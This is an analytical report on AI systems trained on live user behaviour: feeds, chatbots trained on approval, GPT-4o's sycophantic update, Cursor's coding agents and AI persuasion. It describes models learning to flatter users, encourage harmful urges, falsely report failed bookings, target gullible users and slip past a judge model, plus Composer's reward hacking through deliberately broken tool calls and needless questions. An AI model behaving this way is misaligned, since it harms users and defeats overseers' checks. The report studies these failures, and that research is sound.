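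To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with each other, such as separate countries or language groups. This would give them far fewer units to compare than an experiment on individuals does, and elections and other events would affect each community differently. Liu and colleagues point out a related limit, that nearly all research on YouTube, including their own, treats the stock of videos as fixed even though creators respond to what people watch.

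### From influence to learned influence

The experiments provide qualified evidence that feeds influence users, but less evidence about whether training rewards that influence. X's ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it, but its posts had also received nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Showing more popular posts could explain the extra engagement even if nobody's opinions had changed.

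In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, changing the number of hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted. People engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. These results suggest that a ranker learning from engagement would be rewarded for showing politics, but would get little immediate reward for making people dislike the other party. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still detect and train on effects far too small for this experiment to find.

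A difference in what people see isn't enough to show that a system has learned to seek influence. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, bots received more Republican than Democratic videos, and the researchers modeled what TikTok would have recommended if it had used only public metrics such as views, likes, comments and followers. Comparing these models with the real feed can test whether popularity explains the skew. But any remaining skew could come from moderation rules, predictions about viewers or a deliberate choice by the company, and an experiment with bots can't show whether TikTok gains anything from changing its viewers.

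A platform could answer the question with its own data. It would need to know which recommendations change people. To find out, it could fill a small share of slots at random for months, then give everyone the same feed for a while and see whose choices had changed, as Google did with adverts. It would also need the exact reward used in training, including how far into the future that reward is measured, and a record of how likely the system was to make each recommendation.

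The platform could then look for signs that the feed favours some videos more than their immediate reward explains. Suppose users click on two kinds of video equally often. The first kind leaves users as they were, while the second gives them a taste that leads to one extra click over the following month. If the feed shows the second kind 60 per cent of the time, it may have learned to favour videos that change users. To check, engineers would retrain it on the same data without credit for the extra click. If the second kind's share fell to 50 per cent, the extra click would explain the preference. If it stayed at 60, they would have to look for another cause, such as the videos' length or freshness.

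This test could miss the most likely way that a ranker like X's, which predicts only immediate responses, would come to change users. The company's A/B tests might have favoured versions that changed users, even though the ranker's training never did. Checking that would require records of the versions the company rejected as well as those it launched, the measures it used to decide, and each version's effect on users' tastes. If the launched versions changed tastes more than rejected ones with the same short-term engagement, the A/B tests probably favoured influence. The company could then rerun its past decisions without counting the engagement that came from changed tastes, and see whether it would still have launched the same versions.

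## Chat models trained on user approval

Training a chat model on users' approval can change what it writes as well as what it selects, whereas a feed can only show posts that somebody has already made. One possible result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Developers have mostly trained chat models on the judgements of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that users' own ratings are attractive because they cost nothing, new ones keep arriving, and training on them suits a company that wants people to use its product more. The paper then uses simulated users to test what such training could do.

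### Thumbs up from simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. They put it in four settings where bad behaviour might win approval.

| Setting | Conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
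| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The training method was an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which only needs each reply to be rated good or bad. The usual way of learning from raters requires them to compare two replies to the same prompt, which chatbot users rarely do.

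In each round, the current model talks to the simulated users, each played by a language model that rates every reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then trains the model to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. The updated model holds the next round of conversations, so it always trains on its own latest replies (on-policy data).

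The model's early replies were almost all harmless, except for some in the advice setting. It could find worse replies only by chance, when random variation made one slightly more encouraging than usual. This variation was enough for harmful behaviour to appear within a few rounds and grow more extreme. In one case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Training also made larger models behave worse, including one with 27 billion parameters.

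These conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the training was close to myopic. In the therapy setting, the user already wanted encouragement, so the model didn't need to change what she wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a user.

The advice setting comes closer to tampering. Users who chose the harmful action had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to influence users toward that choice because doing so was rewarded. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The method may have been too weak to exploit long horizons, so this result doesn't show that they are safe.

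### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who rewarded harmful encouragement, whom they call "gameable", with users who didn't. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

Part of the explanation may be that the model learns only from the best and worst conversations. The positive examples are the top sixteenth, or 6.25 per cent, of all conversations. If the gameable users' conversations, 2 per cent of the total, all scored highest, they would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

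The model also has to distinguish gameable users from the rest. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, encouraging everyone gets higher ratings on average than giving everyone honest advice only when more than 60 per cent of users are gameable. If it can, it gets the highest ratings by encouraging the gameable users and giving the rest honest advice, however few gameable users there are.

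In the main experiment, the model saw notes about each user, and those for gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Such notes are an unusually clear clue, but the model could also use others. In further tests, half the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue, the model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster. When the model started with identical information about both groups and could tell them apart only by what they said, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

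Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

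### Safety measures that moved the problem

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they only slightly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The safety examples improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so it looked safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Models trained without the safety examples often scored about the same as the original model, and the difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users had been gameable. A model that behaves badly only with certain users can pass a test that doesn't include them.

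The second safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge detected less often. The judge's input included the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error as deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour.

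In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge allowed. No version of the filter worked best in every setting, and training on the removed conversations as bad examples didn't reliably solve the problem.

### The objection that nobody real was involved

Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would react, so they built in the weakness that the model exploited. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to good experiences. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not to measure how common it would be. The result with 2 per cent of users also means that only a small minority of real people would need to give feedback that rewards manipulation.

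They add that repeatedly deploying these models to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and others, in which training on raters' judgements led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. Users may be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has some information about the user but none about the rater.

This is a good answer to doubts about whether such users exist, but it is less convincing on how easily a model could learn from them. Each simulated user rated every reply according to a fixed description, while real users rarely leave ratings and may do so for many reasons. Companies that have trained chatbots on real feedback provide some evidence on this.

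### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works much like a small recommender. A language model writes four possible replies, a second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. User feedback trains only the second model, so the first doesn't learn to write more engaging replies.

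Chai got its training data from users' behavior, without having to ask them anything. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. In another, it counted as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The table shows 30-day results for separate groups of new users, who were given chatbots with different scoring models. All figures are changes relative to a chatbot with no scoring model.

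| What the scoring model predicts | Average conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. If Chai had chosen a model by conversation length alone, it would have missed more than half of the possible gain in retention.

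Explicit ratings were less useful for extending conversations. Users gave the maximum four stars 84 per cent of the time, and scoring models trained on the ratings increased conversation length by at most about 10 per cent.

The paper is a rough draft, with some results still written as "X%", but its live tests show that engagement can be an effective reward for chatbots. They don't show whether the extra conversations benefited users. Irvine and colleagues planned to use the latest conversations to retrain the scoring model and the chatbot in turn.

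### Meta's chatbot learns to say goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies to train the model that writes them. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict the chance that a reply would receive one. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to increase this predicted chance along with scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

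| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the model trained hardest for hearts also began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up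 questions as the original.

Chai's scoring model favoured replies that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured replies that let them end the conversation. Training on user feedback therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot more addictive. How it distorts the chatbot's behaviour depends on when people give feedback and what else tends to happen at that moment. Meta's live test measured hearts rather than retention, so it can't show whether hearts still predicted future use once the model was trained to get them.

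Training on hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

Meta's figures also help address the doubt about Williams and colleagues' simulation. If 2 per cent of messages came from gameable users, and these users left hearts at the average rate, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them, which might be too few to learn from. A billion messages would yield about 20,000, so rare feedback is less of an obstacle for a very large service. The model would still have to find a pattern in those hearts, and Meta didn't report any targeting of vulnerable users.

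Han and colleagues also found that predicted hearts were a good predictor of how many hearts a new model would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained for hearts. They suggest using the prediction, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. Users' approval would then influence the outer loop as well as the training.

### The GPT-4o update

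In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so its account doesn't show how much they contributed.

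OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It relied on the users' response and released the model. Complaints followed almost immediately. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions and then went back to an earlier version.

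Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of that decision in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to flatter users and prolong conversations, but the company chose it anyway.

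This makes OpenAI's proposed remedy look incomplete. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also won on how often people returned. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by return visits over a similar period, it might choose the same model again. A longer test could have shown that people grew attached to the flattery, or that they tired of it, much as YouTube's longer tests supported its decision to demote trashy videos.

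OpenAI defends paying attention to return visits. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and that the company aims to help users thrive. People do return to useful tools, but a return visit doesn't show whether someone came back for help with a spreadsheet or for praise.

Going back to an earlier version didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to a March version, known internally as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also counted among the sycophantic updates. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. A company that runs a feed can often change one weight in the feed's ranking score, but one update to a chat model can change both its tone and its abilities.

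Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show why a chatbot that validates everything can be dangerous, but they don't show how many crises ChatGPT caused, because some of its 800 million weekly users would have been in crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this estimate also doesn't show how many of those cases ChatGPT caused.

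OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling might have used it more. Safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of serious harm had emerged.

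### What flattery does to users

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a sycophantic reply from the traits of the people who seek one. Before running such an experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 chat models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, on average. In 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51 per cent of the time.

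The researchers then ran two randomized experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One chatbot affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so much less often. The table shows how people who got the sycophantic version differed from those who got the other, on scales from 1 to 7.

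| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent better in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would pick the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to apologize.

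This may be because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to discuss their point of view. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes to AI and other differences between participants, so they don't seem to be limited to an unusually vulnerable group.

The experiments had no comparison group that got no advice, so some of the difference between the two chatbots may have come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, and didn't follow up to see whether they apologized or came back to the chatbot. In real conflicts, the person asking is sometimes right, and agreement is then the correct answer.

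The version later published in *Science* reached similar conclusions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that it put the models' extra agreement at 49 per cent, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* reports that it included more than 2,400 participants.

Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist not involved in the study, told WYSU (2026) that sycophantic AI resembles social media because both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops". The experiments support only part of this comparison. They show that people prefer flattery and that it affects their judgement, but the chatbots didn't learn from the participants, so there was no feedback loop.

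They also leave open whether training would reward the influence or only the flattery. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. She gives a thumbs-up because the answer is yes, and then doesn't apologize because she is more confident that she was right. Training on the thumbs-up rewards the model for agreeing with her, but not for the missing apology. If her confidence makes her return more often, though, a reward based on return visits would also reward the model for making her more confident.

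### Training and testing against sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in such cases.

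Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to the New York Times. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose between personalities, including a friendly one. The preference for agreeable replies therefore remained after the fix, and it could still affect which models the company chose to offer.

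A general sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, because its flattery was obvious across many kinds of conversation. The same test might miss a model that flatters only a few people. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers should also inspect conversations like those used in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Outsiders usually can't do this, because only the developer has the conversations.

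## Coding agents retrained on live user behaviour

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, and the company behind it retrains some of those models several times a day on how developers respond to them. These models are a close existing example of agents that learn continually from their users. Like the recommender system behind a feed, they are rewarded based on users' behaviour, but they also write code and run commands.

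Most of the evidence about Cursor's training comes from the company itself. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the accounts of its training call it Cursor.

### When Tab should stay silent

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a small model that predicts a developer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves her cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

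Wrong suggestions are distracting, so a model should show nothing when it can't tell what the developer will do next, which sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

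Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Stay silent |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
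| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |
| 90% | +0.65 | Show it |

Engineers can move the threshold by changing the rewards. With 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one, for example, Tab would maximise its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 40 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

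Tab's learning rule has the same form as the REINFORCE rule used at YouTube, with showing no suggestion as one of the possible actions. Accepting a suggestion makes it more likely to appear in similar code, and rejecting it makes it less likely, though a rejection has only a third of the weight of an acceptance. Showing no suggestion has a reward of zero and so causes no update, but it becomes more common as rejected suggestions become rarer.

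YouTube had to correct for logs from older systems, whereas Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh on-policy data from it. Each step of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The fresh data still has exposure bias, because if Tab stops suggesting some kind of edit, Cursor no longer finds out whether developers would accept it.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and developers accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and they would still accept about 30. They would reject about 49 instead of 70, so the gain would be fewer interruptions. Acceptance shows only that a suggestion looked right to the developer, and Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code worked or how long it lasted.

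*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (RLinf, 2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. RLinf's engineers modified an open-source coding assistant to report a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab, and as rejected if the user made another edit or let ten seconds pass. But they didn't have enough users, so a language model rated the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average rating from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. This shows that the method can increase a language model's ratings, but it doesn't confirm Cursor's results with real developers.

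### A new Composer every five hours

Given a task such as fixing a bug, Composer searches the code, reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back. Cursor was retraining it on live use by March 2026, when Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

Cursor trains its Composer models on live use last. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Composer 2 first learned from a large amount of code and then from simulated Cursor sessions, in which it made several attempts at each task. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, explains why live training can't replace the simulated sessions. Developers won't use a bad model, so they won't give feedback on it. Simulation also lets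 Cursor compare many attempts at the same task, whereas a live user sees only one.

Simulations are limited because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person using it. Cassano adds that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there. Training on real users' behaviour avoids both problems.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from developers' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how developers respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards. Cassano describes these as signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

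The full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
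| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble the reward, so training should improve them whether or not the code gets better. A developer may keep an edit because it is right, because its fault hasn't appeared yet, or because they have stopped checking what Composer writes. If regular use made developers less careful, the reward could rise without the code improving, and readers couldn't tell from these figures.

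### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model writes to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for a discarded example.

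Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of completing a hard task.

| Composer's choice | Expected reward before the fix | Expected reward after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Produce a broken tool call | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, which made a real attempt the better choice for the model. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

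The second hack was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

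Both hacks let the model score zero when it expected a negative score, as Tab does when it makes no suggestion. Cursor designed that option into Tab, but in Composer it arose from details of data processing and reward design.

One possible remedy for the questions is to deduct some reward for each one. With the same invented rewards, Composer does best to ask whenever its chance of success is below 50 per cent. A penalty of 0.2 per question lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. But no single penalty would suit everybody. In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that users differ in how often they want an agent to push back or ask questions.

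The second hack could also have inflated one of Cursor's measures, the share of Composer's edits that stay in the codebase. Suppose developers give Composer 80 easy tasks, on which 95 per cent of its edits stay, and 20 risky ones, on which half stay. If it attempts them all, 86 per cent of its edits stay. If it asks a question instead of making each risky edit, the figure rises to 95 per cent, but the developers lose ten good edits.

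### What users can catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Retraining on live user behaviour could plausibly correct faults that developers notice quickly. Suppose a model has learned in simulation to pass tests by copying the expected answers into the program. A developer who runs the program on her own data will see it fail. She may then complain or delete the code, and either response can lower the reward for such code in the next training cycle.

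Neither of Composer's two hacks is a clear example of this. Monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with finding the broken calls. Developers could see the questions, but the reward continued to favour asking them, whatever developers thought. Users' reactions can correct a model only as far as the reward includes them. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both cases the reward didn't capture that.

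Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulations. During Composer 2's simulated training, engineers noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal tool, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also found ways to exploit artificial tasks, and that Cursor diagnosed these exploits with automated monitoring tools.

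Faults that developers can't see are the hardest case for Cursor's argument. Suppose Composer can either fix a crash properly or write code that hides the error. The proper fix works 80 per cent of the time, and developers see at once when it doesn't. The code that hides the error looks right 95 per cent of the time, but in 40 per cent of all cases it leaves a fault that only appears months later.

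If nobody finds those faults before Cursor calculates the reward, training favours hiding the error, even though this actually works only 55 per cent of the time. The proper fix would earn more only if developers found more than 37.5 per cent of the hidden faults in time. Security holes may be especially hard to catch this way, because a program with one can otherwise work normally. Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant exploited a similar gap.

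Tests and expert code review could catch some of these faults, but simulated training can use the same checks. Live training also exposes people to a hack until somebody fixes it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that a failed attempt wastes some computing time in simulation but gives a real user a bad experience in live training.

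### When the user returns hours later

Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result.

Judging the whole result could close some loopholes. Neither a broken tool call nor an unnecessary question finishes the job, so a developer has reason to mark both down. But she also sees less of how the agent did the work. She may notice that the agent has deleted an inconvenient test if she reviews twenty edits one at a time, but may never check if she just receives a working feature six hours later.

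Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which actions caused success or failure. In Composer 2's simulated training, everything the model writes during an attempt, including its summaries of its own progress, gets the same final reward. If an attempt contains 200 actions and fails because of one, training discourages all 200. The mistake stands out only after many attempts, because the other actions also appear in successful ones.

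For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools and trains the model towards what it would have done with that reminder. This identifies the mistake much more precisely than a single score for the whole task. However, Cursor chooses which improvements the hints describe, and a fault that neither Cursor nor the user notices won't get a hint.

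The five-hour cycle would have to change too. An eight-hour task can't finish within it, so Cursor would have to wait or train on work by an older version of the model. Cassano says his team is shortening the cycle for now to make training more stable, but will have to lengthen it as tasks get longer. It would then take longer for the developers' verdicts to correct a hack.

### Learning from what users write

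Composer's live training reduces a developer's response to a reward, losing most of what she said. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tested a way to train on the words themselves. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that users tried again with some feedback, such as a clarification, in 26.5 per cent of their messages and expressed praise in only 1.25 per cent. Written corrections are therefore far more common than the hearts that users leave on Meta's chatbot.

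In one of the two methods, a small language model uses the user's next message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply, for instance by adding statistics the user asked for. Training then makes the rewrite more likely than the original. In the second method, which doesn't need a correction from the user, the model being trained writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them using a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. Training then favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

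Ten people compared the trained models' replies with those of the original model, and preferred the trained ones 73 to 74 per cent of the time. On a test based on real users' conversations, the first method improved results by 23.4 percentage points when feedback was filtered for quality, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. The filter relied on reward models, so their scores determined which users' corrections were used in training.

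The personal summaries could also help a model to target susceptible users, as the notes did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If a summary recorded that someone likes agreement, a reward model designed to match their preferences might favour flattery. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations and didn't test a live loop, though they expect one to bring much larger gains.

Companies can also use records of live use to train a new model from the start. Cursor says that Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceXAI, was trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on interactions between developers and agents. Such training doesn't require the model to keep learning after release.

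Users' approval can still influence the next model through the outer loop. In his talk, Robinson says that Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests of users' preferences to decide what its tests should measure and which behaviours to reward in the next round. A fault that goes unnoticed in those comparisons can therefore affect the next model's training, even if it takes place entirely in simulation.

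## Differences that strengthen or weaken the comparison

A general agent would differ from a recommender in what it can do, what it knows about its user and what people ask of it. These differences could make some of the recommender's faults worse and remove others.

### Writing the message instead of choosing it

When changing a user's mind would increase engagement, a recommender system can only show her posts that other people have written, while a chat model can write the argument itself and answer her objections. A chat model can therefore cause larger changes in what users think and want, and larger changes are easier to detect and reward during training.

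*Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several reasons why AI might persuade better than people: it can draft many replies and pick the most convincing, it never tires, and it can learn from every user it talks to. Chai's app already picks from several drafts, though it chooses replies that keep people talking.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Each persuader was either a person or one of six AI models. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, and how much further the AI models moved it.

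| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

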